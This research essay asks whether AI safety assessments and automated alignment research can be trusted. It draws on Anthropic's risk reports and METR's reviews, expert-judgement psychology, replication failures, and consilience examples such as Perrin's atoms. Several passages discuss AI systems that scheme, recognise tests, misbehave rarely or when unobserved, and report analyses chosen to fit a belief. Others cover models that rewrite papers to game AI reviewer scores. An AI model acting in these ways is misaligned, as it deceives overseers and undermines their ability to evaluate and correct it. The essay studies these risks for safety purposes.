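Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could periodically condense a large body of research into a few new papers, so that people have few enough to review carefully. A second agent would read only those papers and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and its success would be the score. A fault that runs through the original research would presumably survive the condensing, since the score depends on agreement with the original conclusions.

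The arguments themselves may also become too hard for people to follow. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is already far too long for anyone to read, but this did no harm because a computer could check every step. An equally long argument that a new system is safe would have no such checker.

### When mistakes surface in time

The fourth incident is also relevant to the claim that further work can't repair a mistake that ends in deployment. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then told the affected parties and extended its search. Iteration worked in this case, though slowly, and nothing irreversible had happened in the meantime.

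Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with systems that could cause a catastrophe by failing once. With the models of 2026, a mistaken assessment seems more likely to cause an embarrassing incident that researchers can learn from. If capabilities grow in small steps, mistakes may be serious enough to notice but mild enough to survive for quite a long time. The argument applies fully once that period ends, and deciding when it has ended is another judgement that is hard to supervise.

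### Carlsmith's alternative

Carlsmith had offered much of a reply a year earlier. His target is an AI system that can safely do alignment research at the level of the best human experts, not a superintelligence. To reach it, people would only have to evaluate work about as good as the work they already evaluate. Anyone who thinks human researchers could eventually solve alignment by themselves presumably thinks those researchers could recognise a solution. But Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI's work may be harder to evaluate, because reviewers usually have good reason to believe that a human researcher was honestly trying to get it right, and may not have good reason to believe this of an AI.

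He would automate empirical research first. As well as resembling sciences with a good record, it has some advantages over them. Neuroscientists have only limited access to the brain, whereas alignment researchers can inspect and alter any part of a model and repeat an experiment at the speed of a computer. Once agents can do this work well, developers could use a great deal of it to find better ways of evaluating the conceptual kind. He suggests experiments such as these:

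- Withhold recent results in string theory from a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them.
- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people to find them.
- Build a simple simulated civilisation, have AI systems forecast its future, and run the simulation to see who was right.
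- Train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still grade, as evidence about problems that nobody can grade.

He argues that this is not circular, because building an AI that can do conceptual research need not require much conceptual research, just as building one that can do physics need not require much physics. He also expects commercial incentives to help, because work in biology and AI capabilities is often hard to evaluate too, which gives companies reason to spend heavily on the problem. But he cautions against relying on this. A mistake in capabilities research may result in a failed training run, whereas a flawed safety case may leave no chance to try again. Companies might also automate AI research long before biology, in which case solutions developed for biology would come too late.

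The two sides want similar research. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing non-experts on questions that experts can grade, and testing agents on completed research too recent to be in their training data. They are less confident that success will carry over to questions without known answers, because nobody can measure performance on those directly. They also doubt that breaking a hard question into easier ones, as debate between AI systems does, will remove the need for judgement. Somebody still has to decide, for example, how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the system under assessment.

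Carlsmith accepts that a safety case for the first automated researcher would be partly conceptual, since someone has to combine varied evidence into an estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that this won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. This is probably his main disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues. If people can make the early assessments well, his sequence starts soundly and each stage can improve the next. Otherwise, a decision based on excellent empirical work could still be wrong.

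### Noticing what is missing

Some readers of Carlsmith's essay thought he had drawn the line between normal science and conceptual research in the wrong place. One gave an example from neuroscience. Some sources put the reabsorption time of certain neurotransmitters at about 1 millisecond, and others at about 10. The reader suspected that the shorter figure is really the time the chemical takes to leave the gap between two neurons, mainly by diffusion. A scientist who refused to do conceptual work would repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers, and conclude that results depend on the method. More data of the same sort would not reveal that one experiment was measuring something else. The reader expected some well-known alignment experiments to have the same fault, but did not know which.

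Carlsmith replied that he defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it, not by the kind of thinking it requires. Somebody had to think of diffusion, but an experiment could then test the idea. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual advance, and physicists could test it too. If verifying an insight is easier than having one, developers can reward a model for insights that pass the test.

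The critic answered that this covers only the insights a model offers. If a model points out something a paper has overlooked, a researcher can usually confirm it, because a single example proves that a flaw exists. But to confirm a model's reply that nothing is missing, the researcher would have to look for everything that might be. The critic had already seen language models respond to a theory without mentioning its central confusion.

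Carlsmith thought this was no worse for alignment than for other fields, because nobody can show that a model has suggested the best available architecture either. Another suggestion in the discussion was the more modest standard that a model should raise important considerations about as reliably as human researchers do. This seems a good answer for most research, because overlooking an architecture only makes the result somewhat less efficient. But in a safety assessment, an overlooked way for the system to fail may be the one that mattered. So even if verifying is easier than generating, this helps agents make discoveries much more than it helps them establish that a system is safe.

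Another reader questioned how normal science earned its good record. In this reader's view, a few people with good judgement work out the answer early from indirect evidence, then collect direct evidence until everyone else has to agree, as happened with plate tectonics. Philosophy lacks that last stage, so bad ideas survive and the people who hold them can hire others like themselves. If this is right, an alignment field without decisive tests could contain people or AI systems who know the answer but cannot settle the matter.

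### A safety assessment under outside review

Anthropic has published several assessments of the kind that Bowkis and colleagues describe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The August 2026 version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is much more elaborate. It makes eight claims about misalignment, several of them about things nobody has observed. It claims, for example, that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely, and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, which amounts to saying that no important danger is missing from the list. Anthropic admits that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their capabilities may change suddenly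 with scale. Claude also reviewed the assessment, but its review can hardly count as independent.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside review of this part of the assessment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

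Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

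METR had taken a similar view of earlier assessments. Its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident, but found some of the report's supporting claims weak (METR, 2026). In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about a different risk, that models might automate research with catastrophic results.

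These reviews are some evidence against Bowkis and colleagues' argument, because competent outsiders noticed weak arguments in the assessments. But the outsiders' reasons for still agreeing that the risk was low will not last. Limited capabilities stop being a reason for confidence as models improve, and a few uneventful weeks are poor evidence about a system that might misbehave only rarely or when it expects to succeed.

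Greater access has not removed the need for judgement. In November METR published a more thorough study, for which Anthropic had shared extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain what to make of it.

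Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Cotra had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. With these redactions, readers outside the two organisations have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement without seeing most of the evidence that persuaded it.

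## When expert judgement can be trusted without feedback

METR's reviewers and Anthropic's staff had to rely on judgement where the evidence ran out. Psychologists have studied for decades when such judgement deserves trust. Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made excellent quick decisions, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the errors of confident professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they were surprised to find that they agreed on most of the answer.

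### Skilled intuition, and kind and wicked environments

They adopt Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition. Something in the situation acts as a cue, the cue brings back something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. An intuition of this sort is skilled only if

- the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that really do go with what happens next, and
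- the person has had an adequate chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

An environment can be regular and still involve a lot of luck. Skilled poker players reliably find good bets, even though they lose many of them.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth drew a related distinction between kind and wicked learning environments. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) summarises kind environments as those where feedback is accurate and reliable, and wicked ones as those where it is absent or biased. Meteorologists work in a kind environment because they soon find out whether their forecasts were right. Kahneman and Klein repeat Hogarth's example of a wicked one, in which an early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but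 he did not wash his hands, so he infected patients and made his own predictions come true. Experience made him more confident but no better at diagnosis, which is arguably worse than having no feedback at all.

### Firefighters, stock pickers and psychotherapists

Commanders at a fire usually thought of one option, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work, though Klein had expected them to compare two. This served them well because a building about to collapse tends to give early signs, and commanders soon find out whether they read the signs correctly. Their skill still has limits, and they had never practised on anything like a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the building's heat shielding.

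Stock pickers get plenty of practice but can learn little from it. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have bid up the price. Some pickers do well by luck, and they are likely to mistake it for skill.

Psychotherapists may know a patient very well and get ample feedback on short-term judgements, such as how the patient will react to a remark, but feedback on their long-term predictions is delayed, sparse and ambiguous. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some parts of a job but not others, and they think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Both the professionals and the people watching them find it hard to tell where the skill ends.

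People's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgement can be trusted. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but the feeling persisted. People's confidence often depends on how consistent their evidence is, so weak, repetitive evidence can make them very confident.

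Simple formulas often do better than experts in these conditions. In a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, formulas beat the clinicians in 63, did about equally well in 65 and did worse in 8. The formulas did better because they used weak clues consistently, whereas people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions. The advantage did not come from strong clues that people had overlooked. But a formula needs a measurable outcome and similar past cases, and nobody has a set of superhuman AI systems already sorted into schemers and non-schemers.

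### Political experts

Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of experts in a poor learning environment. Starting in the 1980s, he recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and collected 82,361 forecasts from them over about two decades. The experts typically gave probabilities for three possible outcomes, such as the status quo continuing, more of something, or less of it. Tetlock later compared these probabilities with what happened. On average, the experts did little or no better than someone who gave all three outcomes the same probability. According to Kahneman and Klein, their long-term forecasts were also no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

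Kahneman and Klein attribute experts' failure at long-range political forecasting to the environment. They ask the reader to imagine how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and conclude that such forecasting is impossible. That conclusion may be too quick, because the experts would also have failed if politics did contain usable regularities but feedback came too slowly for anyone to learn them. Practice on questions that resolve sooner might help if slow feedback is the problem, but would be useless if there are no regularities to learn. It isn't clear which of the two better describes forecasts about advanced AI.

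### How hundreds of papers went wrong about depression

Whole fields can go wrong as well as individual experts. Researchers studying candidate genes for depression worked in many competing groups, with peer review and a steady supply of data, and still spent many years on what were probably false positives.

Depression runs in families, so researchers had good reason to look for genes. Scanning whole genomes was too expensive at first, so they chose candidate genes with a plausible biological connection to the disorder. A popular candidate was the gene for the serotonin transporter, the protein that many antidepressants block. A stretch of DNA beside it, called 5-HTTLPR, comes in a short and a long version. In 2003 Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with the short version. Ten years later, a literature search on depression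 and genetic association returned more than 1,500 articles, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, and researchers had tested almost 200 genes.

Small samples made the effects look large. Suppose a team compares 250 patients with 250 healthy people on a variant as common as the short version of 5-HTTLPR. By a rough calculation, the difference is statistically significant only if the odds ratio is at least about 1.28 (1 means no association). Any positive finding from a study of that size therefore looks substantial, even if the true effect is zero.

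Flexible analysis then made positive findings easy to get. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a recent systematic review, describes how such studies combined modest samples with a choice of outcomes and environmental measures. With five measures of depression and four of stress, a researcher can run 20 tests. If there is no real effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Journals prefer positive results, so a significant test is the most likely to be published.

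The papers agreed less than is sometimes claimed. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that few groups agreed with each other, and that researchers usually tried to settle conflicts by pooling studies. Its five pooled analyses of 5-HTTLPR gave odds ratios between 1.05 and 1.20, and three were significant. Pooling can't recover negative results that nobody published. Researchers mostly shared the less explicit view that these were the right genes to study and that the inconsistencies needed explaining.

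Border and colleagues (2019) ended the argument with very large samples. In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, they tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times, using samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence that any candidate variant affected depression, directly or in combination with stress and other circumstances. As a set, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes. They also found that poor measurement of depression was unlikely to explain the null results.

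Depression is still heritable. Matthew Keller, the senior author, explained in University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) that very many variants contribute to it, each with a tiny effect. Some experts had recognised the problem themselves. *Major Depressive Disorder*, a review of the genetic findings, quotes a panel of the US National Institute of Mental Health that recommended abandoning candidate-gene studies in favour of large, unbiased ones.

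The researchers had been getting feedback through significant results, publications and citations, but it depended little on whether the genes mattered. Hogarth would presumably have called this a wicked environment. Their errors were also correlated, because so many groups started from the same assumption and filtered what they published in the same way. More studies of the same kind would not have exposed these errors. Exposing them required a measurement that did not depend on anyone's choice of gene. Alignment researchers have no comparable measurement for scheming in future systems.

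### Replication, and many analysts with one dataset

Candidate genes are an extreme case, but published findings fail to replicate fairly often in other fields too. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat 274 positive findings from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. They found a significant result in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% of the papers when each paper counts once. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

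The replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 definitions of success. Tyner and colleagues also stress that a failed replication does not prove the original finding wrong, and that a finding can replicate and still be wrong if both studies use the same faulty measure. The second warning matters more for alignment, because an honesty test that models can recognise may give the same reassuring result every time it is repeated. Betting markets can help predict which findings will replicate, but they would have the same problem.

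Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of analysts the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds). The teams disagreed because they had many defensible choices to make, such as which other facts about a player to adjust for.

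Readers of a finished paper can't easily work out which analytical choices mattered. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites a similar study by Breznau and colleagues, in which the analytical differences the organisers could identify left 95.2% of the variation in results unexplained. Since 29 expert teams disagreed about red cards, one team's interpretation of a much messier set of alignment experiments should carry a wide margin of error, even when every step is reasonable.

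### AI agents as analysts

Many-analysts studies used to take months of coordination. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran one with AI agents in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, using four models and three datasets, including the red-card records. They also tested five versions of the prompt. One described the hypothesis as implausible, one was neutral, and one called it plausible. The other two told the agent to look for supporting evidence, and the stronger of these openly encouraged it to keep trying analyses until one supported the hypothesis.

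A separate model audited the transcripts of all 4,946 runs and passed 67% of them. It rejected 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs and 48% of Qwen3 Coder's. Depending on the dataset, the share of agents that judged the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical prompt and the most confirmation-seeking one. The audit narrowed this gap but did not close it. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models and found that results differed between runs even when the prompt and settings were identical.

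Bertran and colleagues found that calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a much stronger one in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short statement of belief, for example for or against immigration, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results then diverged, and when choosing which to report, the agents favoured those that suited their beliefs. Given a similar small negative estimate, an anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent suspected differences between countries and planned a further adjustment. Ten rounds of searching may have given a mild bias more opportunity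 to affect the results than Bertran's set-up did.

On immigration and support for the welfare state, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. Reviewers had trouble noticing anything wrong. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 analyses, which had cost about $1.68 each to produce, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40.

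This is fairly direct evidence for Bowkis and colleagues' claim that research can pass review and still mislead. The bias came from the search, so no single analysis needed to contain a mistake, and the reviewers saw only a summary of the analysis the agent finally chose. A reviewer of automated alignment research should therefore ask for everything the agents tried. Balaji and colleagues have built a tool that helps with this by reading the agents' code as well as their reports and flagging decisions that appear only in the code.

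Being able to run many analyses easily also makes a new check possible. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that another plausible way of analysing the same data would have led to a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having many agents analyse the data in different ways. In the human immigration study, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the estimated range. An overall safety assessment could report a similar probability, although the agents might all overlook the same plausible analysis.

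### AI systems as reviewers

Human peer review sets a low standard for consistency. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees, in 2014 and again in 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and also examines individual criticisms. For the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A fully useful criticism had to be correct, significant and well supported.

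| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were fully useful |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

All three AI models are now old, but the best of them already made more useful criticisms, on average, than the best human reviewer. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have encouraged them to leave out weak ones. Large-scale use has also gone reasonably well. The AAAI conference added AI reviews to its 2026 process, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that people preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy, in a survey with 5,834 responses.

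Other results are less encouraging. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been given. The choice of model makes a big difference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" in 47 of 50 reviews by Llama, 21 of 50 by Qwen and 16 of 50 by GPT, compared with 44 of 192 by people. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared ratings of 300 conference submissions and found that models used a narrower part of the scale than people did, and that two of the three models gave comparatively low ratings to the papers chosen for talks. That would be a drawback in a reviewer meant to pick out exceptional research.

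A panel of AI reviewers also provides fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. Kim and colleagues found that criticisms from two different AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. Several AI reviewers who all approve of a safety argument may therefore be repeating one opinion. Adding a single AI reviewer to a human panel seems much more worthwhile, since no human had made about a quarter of the AI criticisms in Kim's study, and most of those were correct.

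Baumann and colleagues also tested how easily an author could game the scores. They gave a language model a paper and its AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper. The rewrites raised scores by 0.45 points on average by changing the style, without improving the science. Training an automated researcher against such a reviewer would therefore probably teach it to game the scores much more thoroughly. AI reviewers seem usable for checking papers alongside people, but risky to train an automated researcher against.

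### What alignment researchers' intuitions are worth

By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, nobody's intuition about whether a superhuman system will scheme deserves much trust, however experienced the person is, because no one has practised on such systems and then learned the answer. Some of the available feedback may even be wicked. A team that trains a model until it passes an honesty test, and then takes the pass as a sign that the training worked, is rather like the typhoid doctor, because it has helped to produce the result that it treats as confirmation.

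One reply is that much alignment work gives fast feedback. A researcher who attacks models with jailbreaks learns within minutes whether an attack works, and one who tunes a training method may see the new honesty score the same day. After a few hundred attempts, their hunches about what will work next, or which surprising result is a bug, probably reflect real skill. The experts in TasteVal who measured random variation before believing an improvement had presumably learned to do so from being wrong.

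The reply is correct, but fractionated expertise limits its scope. Financial analysts can be good at judging whether a company will do well but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, someone may be very good at raising an honesty score but no better than anyone else at deciding what to conclude from the score when the system can recognise the test. The two tasks sound alike, and a reputation earned on one easily carries over to the other. Weighting experts by their past accuracy would not fix this by itself, because that accuracy could only be measured on questions with known answers.

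AI systems that do research have the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree. Training on tasks that are scored quickly gives a model more practice in kind environments than any person could get, but none on questions that have no score. But a developer can ask a model the same question a thousand times, framed differently each time, and measure how much the answer changes, which is impossible with a human expert.

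Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem. Before a team commits to a plan, its members imagine the plan has failed disastrously and take two minutes to write down why. Before approving an AI system, a team could assume the system later turned out to be scheming and ask how the team's assessment had missed this. The exercise brings out doubts that people would otherwise keep to themselves, though the team still has to judge which are serious.

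## Consilience: agreement between independent lines of evidence

When researchers can't check an answer directly, they can try to reach it by several unrelated methods and see whether the results agree. Physicists settled the existence of atoms largely this way, and geologists used the same approach to explain the extinction of the dinosaurs. But methods that look unrelated may share a mistake, especially when the same AI model, or several similar ones, did all the work.

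### What Whewell meant

The word "consilience" comes from *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1847 edition), by the Cambridge philosopher William Whewell. It is a good sign when a hypothesis framed to explain one class of facts predicts more facts of the same kind. Whewell thought it far more convincing if the hypothesis also explains facts of a different kind, which nobody had in mind when framing it. He called this the consilience of inductions, because rules from unconnected subjects "leap to the same point".

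Newton, for example, inferred universal gravitation from the way the sun and planets disturb each other's orbits and the moon's. The same force turned out to explain the precession of the equinoxes, a slow drift in the direction of the Earth's axis that had seemed unrelated. Thomas Young calculated the wavelength of light from the fringes at the edges of shadows and got an answer very close to his earlier one from the colours of thin films. Whewell thought that false theories need a new part for each new class of facts. Supporters of the particle theory of light had to give the particles "fits" to explain thin films and "sides" to explain polarisation.

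Whewell knew of no consilient hypothesis that had later proved false. But one of his favourite examples, the wave theory of light, described waves in the aether, which physicists later abandoned. The mathematics of interference survived, and that mathematics had connected the evidence from shadows with the evidence from thin films. Agreement between lines of evidence supports only the parts of a theory that those lines depend on, which may not be all of it.

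Fisch (1985), in *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions*, points out that later writers use "consilience" quite differently from Whewell. They usually mean that independent lines of evidence support the same conclusion, and this looser sense is the relevant one for a safety assessment. Consilience in this sense differs from replication, which repeats one method along with any flaw in it. It also differs from having a lot of evidence, as the hundreds of papers on depression genes showed, and from consensus, which can arise because people all read the same papers.

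### Thirteen routes to one number

For most of the nineteenth century, scientists argued about whether atoms and molecules were real or a useful fiction. The French physicist Jean Perrin ended the argument between about 1908 and 1913, as Coko recounts in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*. Perrin described thirteen ways to determine Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a mole (a standard quantity) of any substance.

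One of his own methods used Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of microscopic particles in a liquid. If molecules cause the jiggling, the particles should become sparser with height, as air does up a mountain:

ln(n₀/n) = N w h / (R T)

Here n₀ and n are the concentrations of particles at the bottom and at height h, w is the weight of one particle after allowing for buoyancy, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. Perrin could measure everything except N. By October 1908 he had made these measurements with particles of three sizes, about 13,000 particles in all, and each series gave N = 70.5 × 10²². Other physicists had estimated N from quite different phenomena.

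| Phenomenon | Source of the estimate | N, in units of 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | Kinetic theory | About 70 |
| Charge of the electron | Cavendish Laboratory | 43 to 96 |
| Black-body radiation | Planck | 61 |
| Black-body radiation | Lorentz | 77 |
| Radioactivity | Rutherford | 62 to 77 |
| Brownian particles at different heights | Perrin | 70.5 |

N could in principle have been any positive number, so chance is a very poor explanation for estimates this close together. The methods also relied on different theoretical assumptions, so a single false assumption could not have produced the agreement. And most of the physicists worked at about the same time without knowing each other's results, which Coko calls genetic independence. They therefore could not have adjusted their figures, even unconsciously, to match the others, and Perrin remarked on how fortunate this was.

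The evidence did not all agree at first. In 1905 Einstein had derived a formula for how far a Brownian particle should drift in a given time, and three experimenters tried and failed to confirm it. One of them, Victor Henri, concluded that the formula did not apply to his particles. Perrin himself suspected a mistake in Einstein's reasoning. He then had his students measure the drift of particles whose size he already knew, and their roughly 3,000 measurements again gave 70.5 × 10²². This made his argument stronger, because he had dealt with the conflicting result by experiment instead of relying on the number of other results that agreed.

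The modern value of Avogadro's number is 60.2 × 10²². Perrin used the same particles for both of his figures, which were identical and about 17% too high. This suggests a shared error. The agreement was good enough to show that molecules exist, but not to determine the number to three digits.

Philosophers still disagree about how Perrin's argument worked. Robert Hudson thinks Perrin relied on one excellent method, the height experiments, and used it to calibrate the others. Coko replies that the height experiments also had doubtful assumptions, such as that a law about the drag on a falling sphere holds for microscopic spheres, and that Perrin used the agreement between methods to support these assumptions too. If Hudson is right, alignment researchers should look for one very good test, whereas if Coko is right, several doubtful tests can support each other, provided they are doubtful for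 different reasons.

### Traces of an asteroid

Nobody can rerun the end of the Cretaceous period, 66 million years ago, the way physicists could repeat their experiments. *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (Cleland, 2002) describes how researchers study such events without experiments. They collect traces of a past event, propose rival common causes that would explain them, and look for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one of the rivals explains much better than the others.

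Before 1980, the proposed explanations for the dinosaurs' extinction included disease, climate change, volcanoes and an asteroid. Then Luis and Walter Alvarez found about ten parts per billion of iridium in the thin layer of rock that marks the extinction, against a normal level of about 0.3. Only volcanoes or an asteroid could plausibly have put that much there. In 1984 geologists reported extensive deposits of shocked quartz in the same layer, which occurs in impact craters and at nuclear test sites but isn't produced by volcanoes. Most geologists then accepted the impact. They agreed that failing to find a crater would not count heavily against the theory, because the Earth's geology might have erased it. They later found one of the right age in Mexico.

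Palaeontologists accepted the impact but doubted that it had caused the extinction. Their fossil dates were too imprecise to distinguish a sudden event from a decline over as much as 500,000 years. Peter Ward's detailed study of ammonites, shelled sea creatures with a much richer fossil record than dinosaurs, persuaded many palaeontologists that the extinctions were fast and worldwide. Researchers had used chemistry, mineralogy and fossils to answer somewhat different questions. Safety research could easily leave a similar argument incomplete, with several lines of evidence that a model behaved well in tests but none connecting this to how it will behave after release.

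Cleland explains the success of historical science with an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. Events usually leave many more traces than we need to infer that they happened. A few scattered pieces of glass are enough to show that a window broke, and a burglar who wants to leave no evidence has to remove each footprint separately. Events are harder to predict than to infer afterwards. Whether a short circuit will burn down a house, for example, also depends on what is nearby and whether there are sprinklers.

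If this is right, consilience should work better for finding out what an AI system has done than for predicting what it will do. A system that has broken into a computer has probably left evidence in network logs, in its written reasoning and on that computer, and would have trouble falsifying all of it. A system that would misbehave only under conditions it has not yet encountered may have left very little evidence outside its weights.

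### Certifying weapons without exploding them

Nuclear weapons engineers also have to vouch for weapons they cannot test by exploding them. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, after conducting more than a thousand. The weapons have aged since then, and engineers have replaced some of their parts. Even so, the directors of the three national weapons laboratories report every year on whether each type is still safe and reliable, and whether they would need an explosive test to be sure.

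Nuclear weapons engineers combine several kinds of evidence. They dismantle a sample of warheads to look for decay, take X-ray images of mock weapons as conventional explosives crush them, and compress small amounts of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They also simulate whole explosions on supercomputers. For each critical stage, they compare the margin M (how far expected performance is from the point of failure) with the total uncertainty U. They want M/U to be comfortably above 1. The two laboratories that design the nuclear components, Los Alamos and Livermore, also review each other's work.

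All of this evidence depends on the old nuclear tests. If a simulation can't reproduce an explosion from the 1980s, something in it is wrong. But the tests are also a source of correlated error, since both laboratories adjust their simulations to fit the same historical record. Each replaced part also takes a weapon further from any tested design. Alignment researchers are in a worse position because they have no record of superhuman systems that turned out to be safe or unsafe, and because an AI system, unlike a warhead, may behave differently when it is being inspected.

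### What agreement is worth

Bayes' rule shows why independence matters. The odds that a system is safe are the probability that it is safe divided by the probability that it is scheming. Each piece of evidence multiplies these odds by the ratio of its probability if the system is safe to its probability if the system is scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI agent is not scheming. Suppose each paper reports "safe" with probability 0.9 if the agent is safe and 0.3 if it is scheming. One "safe" report then multiplies the odds that the agent is safe by 3. If the papers are independent, ten such reports multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

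Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 10% chance that it is false. Bowkis and colleagues mention the persona selection model, roughly the theory that training selects which character an AI plays. If the assumption is false, each paper says "safe" with probability 0.9 whatever the system is like. The chance that n papers all say "safe" about a safe system is 0.9ⁿ, as before. For a scheming system it is now 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.3ⁿ. Dividing the first by the second gives

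factor = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/3ⁿ),

which can never exceed 10. The table shows the remaining risk for someone who started with even odds.

| Papers, all reporting "safe" | Factor if independent | Remaining risk | Factor with a shared assumption | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 2.5 | 29% |
| 2 | 9 | 10% | 5 | 17% |
| 3 | 27 | 3.6% | 7.5 | 12% |
| 5 | 243 | 0.4% | 9.6 | 9.4% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.002% | 10.0 | 9.1% |

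After about five papers, more research of the same kind adds almost nothing, and even a thousand papers would leave a risk of 9%. This can happen even if no individual paper contains a mistake. Somebody who treats the ten papers as independent will be far too confident. Varying the assumptions reduces the risk much more than adding papers. If five of the ten papers relied on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 10% chance of being false, the combined factor would be about 93 and the remaining risk about 1%.

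Unanimous results should also make people slightly more suspicious of the assumption. In this example, ten reports of "safe" raise the probability that the assumption is false from 10% to 18%, because papers that report "safe" regardless of the truth are quite likely to agree.

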